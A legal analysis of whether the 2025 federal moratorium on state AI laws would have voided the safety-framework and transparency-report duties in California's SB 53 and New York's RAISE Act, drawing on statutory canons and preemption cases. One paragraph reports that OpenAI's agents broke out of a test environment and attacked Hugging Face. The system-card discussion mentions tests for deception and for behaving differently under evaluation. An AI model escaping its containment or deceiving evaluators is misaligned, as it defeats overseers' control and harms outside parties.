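The main document in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was the "written safety and security protocol" that a large developer had to implement before deploying a frontier model (§ 1421(1)(a)). The definition in § 1420(12) called for "documented technical and organizational protocols", almost the same wording as California's, but it also set a standard for their content. The protocol had to describe "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of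 critical harm" if they worked. It also had to describe reasonable cybersecurity, detail the testing procedure and name senior staff responsible for compliance. Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, a higher casualty threshold than California set for catastrophic risk, or at least $1 billion in damages.

The word "reasonable" separates this version from SB 53. A company that posted a frank account of weak safeguards in California would have described how it approaches mitigation, as subdivision (a) requires, but the same text might not have counted as a safety and security protocol in New York.

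The developer then had to "conspicuously publish" a copy with appropriate redactions and send that copy to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services (§ 1421(1)(c)). The grounds for redaction resembled California's but also included employee and customer privacy. On request, the developer had to give officials access to a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. SB 53's publication section gives California no such right to see redacted material.

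The bill was also much stricter about records. The developer had to "retain" an unredacted copy of the protocol, with records and dates of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years (§ 1421(1)(b)). For the same period, it had to keep information on the specific tests used to assess the model and their results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure (§ 1421(1)(d)). The duty to keep test information fits the narrow, engineering sense of "documentation" better than anything in SB 53.

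Under § 1421(3), the developer had to review the protocol every year, taking account of its models' new capabilities and of industry practice. After materially modifying the protocol, the developer had to republish it and resend it to the state. The bill set no deadline for this and didn't require a justification.

The June bill had no equivalent of the transparency report. Instead, it tied the protocol requirement to deployment. Its definition of "deploy" was broader than California's and covered using a frontier model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. A company whose staff used an unreleased model for ordinary office work would probably have needed to publish a protocol for it.

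An earlier New York State Senate print, dated 3 June, was even stricter. It would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It also required a protocol specific enough for a third party to check whether the company had followed it. Companies about to become large developers would have had to write a protocol before training began and send it to the state. The sponsors dropped all three duties on 9 June but kept the requirement for test records.

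#### The law as amended

The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. Section 1421(1) uses the same four verbs, "write, implement, comply with" and "publish", and lists the same ten topics, lettered (a) to (j). The annual review and the 30-day deadline are in § 1421(2), the transparency report and the system card rule in § 1421(3), and the redaction rules in § 1421(5). *S. 8828* drops the protocol's standard of reasonableness, the test records and the state's access to a fuller copy. Developers must now keep an unredacted copy only if they have redacted something, and only for five years.

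New York's legislature said in its findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them were giving information that was "consistent and sufficient". It therefore wanted disclosures that were mandatory, standardized and objective.

The wording differs from California's in one place that could matter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while a California one must describe how the developer "approaches" them. Gluck considers only the verbs and thinks the difference may have no practical effect, though "handles" might suggest more about day-to-day operation. "In detail" is harder to dismiss, because a regulator could cite it against a vague framework, and New York's regulator can also make rules spelling out what it means.

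New York also requires a disclosure statement that California does not. Under § 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and three contacts, but contains nothing about how a model works or what it might do. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes, and must pay a share of the costs of the oversight office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. Like California, New York requires summaries of internal-use risk assessments. Under § 1422(2), developers must send these to the oversight office quarterly unless it agrees to another schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

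Both states limit their civil penalties to large developers. New York's § 1427 penalizes a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", and California's attorney general can likewise sue a large developer over a missing document, according to Gluck's summary of section 22757.15. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic transparency report, but these provisions don't penalize them if they fail to do so. Since the House moratorium barred only enforcement, it would have changed little for them.

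### The duties side by side

All three texts repeatedly use the word "document" or related words. The framework and the protocol are both defined as "documented" protocols. SB 53's redaction rule applies when a developer "publishes documents", and New York's penalty applies when a developer fails to produce a compliant document. A law firm's summary of the June 2025 bill in the National Law Review grouped the protocol duties under the heading "Pre-Deployment Documentation and Disclosures". A developer could have quoted this language to argue that these were documentation requirements.

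The table lists each duty using the statute's own verb. The California citations refer to subdivisions of section 22757.12. The table omits incident reports and notices to employees, which other parts of the laws cover.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write a safety framework or protocol** | "write" (a) | "implement a written" protocol, § 1421(1)(a) | "write", § 1421(1) | Developer's own files, until publication |
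| **Publish it** | "publish" (a) | "publish" a redacted copy, § 1421(1)(c) | "publish", § 1421(1) | Public |
| **Give it to the state** | None | "transmit" the redacted copy; "grant" access to a fuller one, § 1421(1)(c) | None | State |
| **Review it every year** | "review" and "update" (b)(1) | "conduct an annual review" and "make modifications", § 1421(3) | "review" and "update", § 1421(2)(a) | Developer's own files |
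| **Publish material changes** | "publish" with a justification within 30 days (b)(2) | "publish", no deadline, with a copy to the state, § 1421(3) | "publish" with a justification within 30 days, § 1421(2)(b) | Public; also the state under the June 2025 bill |
| **Issue a transparency report for each new model** | "publish" (c)(1) | None | "publish", § 1421(3)(a) | Public |
| **Add risk summaries to that report (large developers)** | "include" (c)(2) | None | "include", § 1421(3)(b) | Public |
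| **Summarize assessments of risk from internal use** | "transmit" (d) | None | "transmit", § 1422(2) | State |
| **Explain redactions** | "describe" (f)(2) | None | "describe", § 1421(5)(b) | Public |
| **Keep what was redacted** | "retain" for five years (f)(2) | "retain" the full protocol for the model's deployment plus five years, § 1421(1)(b) | "retain" for five years, § 1421(5)(b) | Developer's own files |
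| **Keep records of tests** | None | "record" and "retain" for the model's deployment plus five years, § 1421(1)(d) | None | Developer's own files |
| **File a company disclosure statement** | None | None | "filed" and "renewed", § 1428 | State |

### A framework published under SB 53

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document applies relevant parts of the company's existing voluntary Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic similarly wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which it had endorsed partly because the law left developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

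OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is about twenty pages long and identifies itself as the company's frontier AI framework under the California law. It is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI needs under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That explains some of its vocabulary, such as "systemic risk", which it uses for both the European and the Californian concept. It does not mention the RAISE Act.

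The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers for three of them. In cyber offense, a Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to what public resources offer, or some technical assistance with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new attack strategies from only a high-level goal. OpenAI uses these tiers to address topic (a)(2), on thresholds.

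OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Its loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, apart from those on AI self-improvement. SB 53 doesn't obviously forbid this, since an unfinished approach still counts as an approach. It would be harder to defend in New York, where the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the risks the law covers.

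On mitigation and deployment, topics (a)(3) and (a)(4), the framework commits OpenAI to withhold a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce it enough. It doesn't give a number for "acceptable". Whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Under the framework, OpenAI also keeps internal records of why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might undermine that conclusion. Neither state's law expressly requires these records.

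The framework covers the remaining topics unevenly. The security chapter is fairly specific about protecting model weights, listing encryption, approval by several people and logged access. The chapter on outside experts is one paragraph, and it mostly describes what OpenAI "may" do. The framework's update process includes publishing material changes and their justification within 30 days. The framework has much less detail on when a modified model needs a new transparency report. In it, OpenAI promises to update its model reports in certain circumstances, but ties this to models covered by the European law, and says that a changed risk profile may lead to lighter tests.

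### A transparency report published under SB 53

Under OpenAI's framework, the company records the results of its assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with California's transparency report. It also publishes details in system cards when a model launches. A system card with the required contents meets SB 53's transparency report requirement, whatever it is called.

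OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, goes far beyond the legal minimum. It opens with a safety overview, the model's training data and a short chapter on OpenAI's internal use of the model. The next chapters cover harmful requests, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, health questions and invented facts. SB 53 does not explicitly require any of these topics. About fifty pages deal with alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability (whether people can detect when it misbehaves). They include tests of whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users or behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated. They also report evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and (c)(2)(C) requires large developers to summarize this kind of third-party involvement. The assessments under the Preparedness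 Framework begin on page 71.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control.

The dispute depends on how the two documents fit together. The framework lists loss of control as a risk that OpenAI currently estimates. If OpenAI assessed Astra for this risk under the framework, (c)(2) required a summary of the assessment and its results. If it did not, the better complaint is that the company failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI could perhaps point to the chapters on alignment and monitorability, which are clearly relevant to loss of control. A critic could answer that running behavioral tests is not the same as placing the model in one of the framework's tiers.

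OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has sections on internal deployment, safeguards, threat modeling, and biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and rated Astra alone "High" for self-improvement. Those labels come from the voluntary Preparedness Framework. The framework OpenAI published for SB 53 uses Tiers 1 to 3, so anyone checking the card against it has to work out which tier "Critical" corresponds to.

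## Whether "documentation" includes published frameworks and reports

The House moratorium defined artificial intelligence, AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, but not "documentation". A court would have had to work out the term's meaning from ordinary usage, the surrounding words and its use in other laws.

On a broad reading, a documentation requirement is any duty to produce a document about an AI model or system, which clearly includes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require. On a narrow reading, "documentation" means technical records that a developer keeps about a system or gives to customers and regulators. A public statement of company policy would then be something else, such as a disclosure or report.

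The broad reading, that "documentation" includes published frameworks and reports, is somewhat stronger. The choice of reading matters less than it seems, because the list also includes "or other requirement", which probably covers publication even if "documentation" does not.

### Ordinary and technical meanings

In everyday English, documentation is paperwork that proves or explains something, as when a bank asks for documentation of a borrower's income. In computing, it is written material explaining how software or hardware works and how to use it. Frazier and Thierer, in their guide for the R Street Institute, expected courts to give the moratorium's words their ordinary meaning unless the text pointed to a technical one.

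The text supports either reading. "Documentation" comes right after "design, performance, data-handling", which all concern how a system works, so it may mean engineering records. But it comes right before "civil liability, taxation, fee", which have nothing to do with engineering. A judge could reasonably conclude that such a mixed list does not give any of its words a technical sense.

Even the technical sense of "documentation" covers a good part of what the states require. Much of a transparency report, such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses, is what a software company would put in a product's documentation. Making the report public does not change that, since most software documentation is also public.

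A safety framework fits the term "documentation" less well than a transparency report does, because it describes how a company makes decisions about all its frontier models, and nobody needs it to use one. A state's lawyers would therefore have had a better case that the framework wasn't documentation, but they would still have had to explain why SB 53 itself defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols".

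The narrow reading also separates writing from publishing, which doesn't help the states much. Both laws require a developer to write a framework and then publish it. If a court held that a state could make a developer publish its safety protocols but not write them down, because that is documentation, a developer that had written nothing would have nothing to publish. To save the whole duty, the state would have had to argue that a framework is not documentation even before it is published, because it describes how the company behaves and not how a model works. Whether the public could read the framework would not have mattered to that argument.

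### How other AI laws use the word

By May 2025, legislators in California, Colorado and the European Union had all used "documentation" in AI laws, but in different ways.

California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires the developer of a generative AI system to "post on the developer's internet website documentation regarding the data used" to train it. This documentation includes a high-level summary of the datasets, covering details such as their sources, their copyright status and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law therefore uses "documentation" to cover a summary that any member of the public can read, and does not require engineering records.

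*House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, Treon's news report on the committee vote, is the best evidence of usage for the broad reading. Treon used AB 2013 as the example of a law that the moratorium would make impossible to enforce, and described it as requiring developers to "post documentation". But that phrase follows the statute's own wording, so it is not independent evidence of what "documentation" means.

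The Colorado AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, supports the narrow reading. It covers "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. A developer must give the businesses that deploy its system "documentation disclosing" the system's known limitations and a summary of its training data, as well as "documentation describing" how the developer evaluated the system. A separate subsection requires the developer to post on its website "a statement summarizing" its high-risk systems and how it manages the risk of discrimination.

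This website statement is the closest thing in the Colorado Act to a published safety framework, and the legislature did not call it documentation. A state could have argued that AI statutes use "documentation" for detailed material that businesses give each other, and other words for what a company tells the public.

But the Colorado usage isn't perfectly consistent. One of the items developers must give deployers is also a "general statement", about the system's foreseeable uses and misuses. The Act expects developers to pass on some documentation through "artifacts such as model cards", and SB 53 lets a company publish its transparency report in a model card, so the same file could be documentation in Colorado and a transparency report in California.

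The EU AI Act of 2024 separates the terms more carefully. Under Article 11, the technical documentation of a high-risk system "shall be drawn up before that system is placed on the market" to show the authorities that the system complies. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model", including how they trained and tested it, and to give this documentation to regulators on request. Providers must also publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This summary contains much of the same information as what California calls documentation.

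The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar distinction for safety frameworks. One measure in its safety chapter covers documentation that companies keep for the regulator, and another, on public transparency, covers publishing summaries of their frameworks and model reports. The code shows that a distinction between documenting and publishing makes sense to people who work on frontier AI rules, but it can't show what the House meant because it came out after the Senate had removed the moratorium.

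| Law and duty | Words for the document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| **AB 2013**, training data | "documentation regarding the data used" | Public |
| **Colorado AI Act**, system information | "documentation disclosing", "documentation describing" | Businesses that deploy the system, and other developers |
| **Colorado AI Act**, website notice | "a statement summarizing" | Public |
| **EU AI Act**, Article 53, model information | "technical documentation of the model" | Regulators, on request |
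| **EU AI Act**, Article 53, training content | "a sufficiently detailed summary" | Public |

The European examples are weaker evidence than they look. EU legislators wrote "technical documentation", and the adjective would be unnecessary if "documentation" already meant technical records. The House text uses the word without that adjective. EU technical documentation also overlaps in content with safety frameworks, since for a high-risk system it must include a detailed description of the provider's risk management. So the EU distinction depends mostly on who reads the document, and nothing in the House text limits "documentation" to particular readers.

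None of these laws would have bound an American court. AB 2013 would probably have carried the most weight, because it belongs to the class of state AI laws that the moratorium was meant to suspend. It would be odd if a federal ban that listed "documentation" requirements did not cover a state law that expressly requires AI developers to post documentation.

### The argument from "reporting procedures"

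The best textual argument for the narrow reading is that the rule of construction uses the word "reporting" a few lines earlier. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have spared state laws that "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures" to help people adopt AI, and the version that passed the House also mentioned reporting. Courts usually presume that when Congress uses two different words in one provision, it means two different things. Since the drafters wrote "documentation" rather than "reporting" in the list of requirements, they may not have meant the list to include reports.

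However, "reporting procedures" appears among licensing, permitting, zoning and procurement, which all involve dealing with a government office, so "reporting" most naturally means sending information to an agency. That describes the summaries of internal-use risk that developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services, but not a framework on a company's website. If the argument worked, it would protect the confidential filings better than the public documents, which are the main part of both laws.

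The presumption that different words have different meanings is also weak in a paragraph that repeats itself. The drafters included "fee" in the list of requirements and then set a separate condition for fees. They evidently did not take care to keep their terms distinct, so a judge would have had little reason to assume that "documentation" and "reporting" never overlap.

The reference to reporting protected state laws that made reporting simpler, so the drafters seem to have regarded reporting as a burden on AI adoption. It would be strange if they had wanted to spare laws that reduce this burden and also leave states free to impose new reporting duties on AI companies alone. A state could have replied that the drafters had thought about reporting and still left it out of the forbidden list, but that reply is weak because the list continued after "fee" with "or other requirement".

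### What "or other requirement" adds

Frazier and Thierer's guide mentions a canon of interpretation under which a list of specific things may imply that Congress meant to exclude anything unlisted. They applied it to the exceptions, so that a state law outside them would have no protection. A state might have tried to apply it to the list of requirements, which omits the words "publication" and "disclosure", but that list ends with "or other requirement", which expressly makes it incomplete.

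The word "requirement" is broad. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), a case about federal limits on state pesticide labeling rules, the Supreme Court described a requirement as "a rule of law that must be obeyed". Large developers' duties to publish frameworks and reports fit that description because the state can seek civil penalties from a company that ignores them.

A state's best answer would have been the canon *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). When a general term follows a list of specific ones, courts often limit the general term to things similar to those listed. For example, federal arbitration law exempts employment contracts of "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce. In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court held that "any other class of workers" meant transportation workers, because seamen and railroad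 employees work in transportation. The exemption therefore did not cover an employee of an electronics store.

The canon has an obvious attraction here. If "other requirement" means every requirement of any kind, the drafters had no reason to name seven kinds first. But to apply the canon, a court has to find something that the listed items have in common, and that is difficult with this list. The possible answers include:

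- **Rules that change the AI product.** This fits design, performance and data handling. It does not fit taxes, fees or civil liability, so it cannot be what all the items share.
- **Rules that impose a cost on AI companies.** This fits everything in the list. It also fits publication duties, which take staff time and carry penalties.
- **Rules that deal either with a system's technical properties or with money.** This might keep a public policy statement out, provided "documentation" means technical records. But it joins two unrelated traits for no better reason than to produce that result.
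- **Burdens that a state places on AI because it is AI.** This fits the exception for generally applicable laws. Publication duties that apply only to frontier developers clearly belong here.

Courts do not apply the canon when they cannot find a suitable common trait. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), a prisoner sued over missing belongings, and the Court had to decide whether prison officers came within the phrase "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer". The Court refused, 5 to 4, to limit the phrase to officers who do customs or excise work, partly because the word "any" is broad and partly because the named officers shared no relevant trait.

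The canon fits the moratorium's list better than it fits the phrase in *Ali*, because the list has several specific items before the general one. But like that phrase, the list begins with "any", and its items have even less in common. A court could have applied the canon or declined to.

The canon would probably not have excluded a duty to publish a framework. It limits a general term to things that resemble the listed items, and a duty to write and publish a document about a system's risks closely resembles a duty to document the system. A judge who thought that publishing a framework isn't quite "documentation" would still have had to decide that it isn't similar to documentation before excluding it. The canon would more easily have excluded something unlike the listed items, such as a rule that protects employees who warn the authorities about danger.

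A state would have had to show both that "documentation" has a narrow technical meaning and that publication duties are too different from every listed item to count as an "other requirement". The first argument could have persuaded some judges. The second would have been much harder to win, unless the state could show that the duties were not "substantive".

### Paperwork under other preemption statutes

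No court interpreted the moratorium, but courts and Congress have dealt with state paperwork requirements under other federal laws. Those examples help in judging whether a duty to supply information can count as real regulation. They are less useful for determining the exact scope of "documentation".

The most relevant decision is *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016). Vermont was building a database of health care claims and required health insurers and employers' health plans to send it data on treatment and payments. Liberty Mutual, which ran its own health plan for employees in many states, objected under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which preempts state laws that "relate to" a benefit plan. Vermont argued that it only wanted information for health policy and was not telling any plan what to cover.

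The Supreme Court ruled against Vermont by 6 to 2. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion described reporting, disclosure and recordkeeping as "central to, and an essential part of" the uniform system of plan administration under ERISA. If Vermont could impose its own reporting rules, other states could too, and a national plan would have to comply with all of them. Vermont's purpose in collecting the data differed from that of the federal rules, but the majority held that this did not matter. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that the two sets of rules required different information and that Vermont's did not interfere with how plans worked.

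The majority's reasoning could have helped a developer. California and New York might have argued that a duty to publish information does not regulate the AI model itself, but Vermont made much the same argument about health plans and lost. The concern about complying with many states' reporting rules also resembles the main argument for the moratorium, that AI companies should not face a patchwork of state laws.

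But *Gobeille* does not settle the matter. "Relate to" is one of the broadest phrases in any preemption clause, and the House instead used "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating." The Court was also protecting ERISA's detailed federal rules on reporting and disclosure from state additions, while the moratorium had no federal reporting rules to protect. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, drew the same general contrast when he told Bracy, a journalist at the IAPP, that federal moratoriums were rare and usually covered specific technologies that the federal government already regulated, such as commercial drones.

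A state could also have used the wording in *Gobeille* to argue that "documentation" is closest to recordkeeping and does not cover disclosure. The Court named reporting, disclosure and recordkeeping separately, and ERISA has rules for each. On this argument, Congress would have written "disclosure" if it had meant to include it.

Federal law on transporting hazardous materials is even more specific. It preempts state rules on certain subjects unless they are substantively the same as the federal rules. One of those subjects is "the preparation, execution, and use of shipping documents", including what they contain and where the carrier keeps them. Firefighters at a crash use these papers to find out what is in the truck. The law lists the "written notification, recording, and reporting" of accidental releases as a separate subject.

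This statute shows that Congress sometimes preempts state rules on paperwork as well as on packaging and labeling, which supports the idea that "documentation" in the moratorium was a deliberate target. A state arguing for the narrow reading could point out that Congress listed the documents that travel with dangerous goods separately from the reports that follow an accident. A model's technical records are rather like shipping papers, since they tell the people handling a product what it is, but a company's published safety policy has little in common with them.

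The comparison fails because the hazardous materials statute has a closed list of subjects, while the moratorium's list is open. Under a closed list, it matters exactly which documents each item covers. If a state rule falls outside the list, a challenger has to rely on some other ground, such as a conflict with federal law. Under the moratorium, a rule requiring a document that didn't count as "documentation" could still have been covered by the phrase "or other requirement".

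### Readings from May and June 2025

People outside Congress who analyzed the moratorium at the time generally expected it to block laws like the RAISE Act, but they gave much less thought to which word in its text would have that effect.

Iskandar Haykel's *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (6 June 2025) came closest to addressing the question. Haykel wrote it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that saw some benefits in federal preemption but thought this version was too broad. Haykel concluded that both the House and Senate texts would curb laws that impose "design, documentation, or performance requirements" on frontier AI, and gave the RAISE Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 as examples.

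Haykel did not explain which parts of the RAISE Act were documentation requirements. The paper cites an Assembly version of the bill that Haykel consulted on 30 May, before the legislature revised it in June. That version did much more than require documents, so Haykel's conclusion could have been right about the bill as a whole even if the moratorium would not have blocked the publication duties alone.

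The paper also rated several existing state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. AB 2013 received the highest rating, "likely", because it regulates AI by requiring developers to disclose information about training data. SB 942, a California law that requires AI companies to label generated content and offer detection tools, was also rated "likely" because of its disclosure requirements. Neither explanation mentions "documentation", even though AB 2013 uses the word.

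The Colorado AI Act was also "likely", but for a different reason. Haykel relied on the civil liability it created for developers, and pointed out in a footnote that "civil liability" appears in the moratorium's list. The paper did not use the Act's documentation duties, which would have matched the list at least as directly. Elsewhere, it gives "accessible documentation of system capabilities and evaluations" as an example of a transparency measure, so Haykel was evidently willing to use "documentation" for material that outsiders could read.

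Haykel thought the moratorium would only "possibly" void a Wisconsin law that requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content. A court might decide that the law regulates what AI produces rather than AI itself. Frontier developers challenging SB 53 or the RAISE Act could not have lost on that ground, because the duties in those laws concern the models themselves and the companies that build them.

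Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, also used the RAISE Act as an example. They warned that it and a similar Illinois bill would subject developers to "bespoke reporting requirements" and regular outside audits, with costs that would add up for smaller companies. Under the narrow argument, "reporting" differs from "documentation", but Frazier and Thierer cited these reporting requirements as a reason to pass the moratorium. In their guide, they also listed documentation standards among the things the ban would probably cover at a minimum, but they did not explain what counts as documentation.

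The Senate Commerce Committee document on affected state laws came from Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, not from the committee as a whole. It listed AB 2013, SB 942 and the Colorado AI Act among the laws the moratorium would preempt. It also predicted that states could no longer enforce the risk-assessment requirements in their privacy laws as applied to AI systems, and it named 17 states with such laws. Companies usually meet such requirements by producing a written analysis, so the document is some evidence that opponents expected the moratorium to block paperwork requirements. But it does not mention the RAISE Act or any other frontier law, use the word "documentation", or connect particular laws to particular items in the moratorium's list of requirements.

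Supporters and opponents of the moratorium had different reasons to read it broadly. Opponents wanted to show how many laws it would suspend. Supporters wanted to reassure people about consumer protection law, but had no reason to play down the effect on frontier AI laws, which were among the laws they wanted to stop. Their agreement is good evidence that informed readers expected publication duties to be at risk, but weak evidence about what "documentation" means, because nobody on either side offered an argument about it.

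The House's own papers add almost nothing to the thin record that Hung described. The House Budget Committee's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a draft report on the whole bill, explains that the committee's job was to combine eleven other committees' submissions "without substantive revision". The Budget Committee therefore would not have clarified the word "documentation".

Members discussed the moratorium in general terms at a House subcommittee hearing on AI regulation a week after the committee vote. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said his state's AI Act, which he had voted against as a state legislator, would discourage innovation and add to the patchwork of state laws. His remarks fit the general case for preemption but do not show whether he considered the Act's paperwork a problem in itself.

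The committee's majority staff had the clearest opportunity to explain the list. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025) is a memo that went to members two days before they met and briefly explains each section. It restates the ten-year moratorium in one sentence and then moves on to the definitions. It does not mention "documentation", frontier AI laws or the rule of construction, so a member who relied on it would not have learned that the moratorium had any exceptions. The memo's section on selling radio spectrum does explain a different rule of construction, which protected two federal agencies' authority over spectrum.

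## Whether the duties are "substantive", and the duty to follow a published framework

Under the rule of construction, a law lost its protection only if it imposed a "substantive" requirement from the list. A state that had lost the arguments over "documentation" and "or other requirement" could still have argued that a duty to publish a safety framework is not substantive, because the developer decides what goes into it. That argument has some force for the publication duties, but almost none for the duty, in the same sentence of SB 53, to comply with the published framework.

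### What the adjective modifies

"Substantive" comes directly before "design", and a reader could take it to modify only that word. A state would then lose protection for any documentation requirement, however trivial. If "substantive" modifies the whole list, the state would lose protection only for substantive documentation requirements.

Under the series-qualifier canon, courts normally read a modifier at the start or end of a list of parallel nouns or verbs as applying to every item. The textbook example is the Fourth Amendment's protection against "unreasonable searches and seizures," which does not forbid reasonable seizures.

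The Supreme Court applied the canon in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid kept getting text messages about logins to a Facebook account he didn't have, and he sued under a federal law on automatic dialing equipment. The law covered equipment that could store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". Duguid argued that this phrase described only "produce", so a system that merely stored numbers was covered. The Court held that it described both verbs, and Facebook won. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but warned against treating the canon as a firm rule, because many ordinary English sentences break it.

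The canon covers modifiers at the start of a list, as in the moratorium, as well as at the end, as in *Duguid*. The grammar of the moratorium is also simpler, because "substantive", "design", "performance" and "documentation" all describe "requirement", the noun at the end. If "substantive" applied only to "design", it would have no effect, since a design rule that was not substantive would still be covered by "or other requirement".

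"Substantive" fits a few items on the list badly. It is hard to say what a substantive fee would be, especially as the House set a separate condition for fees. Still, McDermott Will & Emery summarized the whole list as certain "substantive" requirements, and most lawyers would read it that way.

### Content, form and filing

The moratorium does not define "substantive". In law the word usually means the opposite of "procedural", and in ordinary speech it can also mean "considerable".

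The Supreme Court discussed the legal sense of "substantive" in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019). A Medicare statute required the government to consult the public before changing a "substantive legal standard". The hospitals that sued argued that a substantive standard creates rights and duties, while a procedural one governs how to enforce them. The Court ruled for the hospitals without fully adopting their definition. If a court had applied that definition to the moratorium, the publication duties would easily have counted as substantive. SB 53 creates an obligation to publish, and its procedural part is the rule that the attorney general must bring a civil action to collect the penalty.

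The trouble with this definition is that nearly every "requirement" creates a duty, so the adjective would exclude very little. A judge who wanted it to do some work might instead have separated rules about what a document must contain from rules about its form or how to file it. Three imaginary state rules show the difference:

- A developer that sends safety documents to a state office must upload them as searchable files. This is a rule about form and filing, and it leaves the content alone.
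- A developer must publish the share of dangerous requests that its model refused in testing. This prescribes content, though any number will do.
- A developer must publish evidence that its model refused at least 99% of those requests. Here the document is a way of proving that the model meets a standard.

The first rule is the best candidate for a documentation requirement that isn't substantive, and the third is plainly substantive. The duties in California and New York resemble the second, so a state would have had to argue that the second also falls outside the list.

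### The state's best case

A state could have started with the legislature's own description of the bill. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its disclosures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The word "whether" suggests that a company could admit to having no method for some risk and still comply. The committee also listed provisions removed from the bill to meet opponents' objections, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million.

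The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) similarly describes SB 53 as Scott Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates on how companies operate. The California Legislature's findings in *SB 53* (2025) declare an intent "to create more transparency" and add that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. A state's lawyer could have read this as an admission that the act itself sets no standard of care.

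In August 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A requirement to monitor models is substantive on any definition. OpenAI asked for it because SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they approach such matters.

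The strongest legal comparison is probably the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement on the environmental effects of major projects. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency must discuss how to reduce environmental harm but need not adopt a plan to do so. The Court contrasted the Act's procedures with "substantive, result-based standards". On 29 May 2025, a week after the House passed the moratorium, the Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* and called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". If the best-known federal duty to write a report on prescribed topics is procedural, a state could have argued that SB 53 is procedural too.

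The comparison has limits. The environmental statute tells agencies how to reach their own decisions, and no agency pays a fine for a poor statement, while a private developer covered by SB 53 must publish its risk methods or face a penalty of up to $1 million. *Robertson* also depended on the agency's freedom to write a plan and not carry it out, and SB 53 does not give developers that freedom.

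#### The presumption against preemption

A state would also have asked the court to resolve any remaining doubt in its favor under the presumption against preemption. The usual source is *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), in which the Supreme Court looked for the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". For decades the Court also used the presumption to decide how far express preemption clauses reached. *Altria Group v. Good* (2008) has the most helpful version for a state. The Court said there that when an express clause has more than one plausible reading, courts ordinarily accept the reading that disfavors preemption. A state could have invoked this rule because "substantive" has at least two plausible readings.

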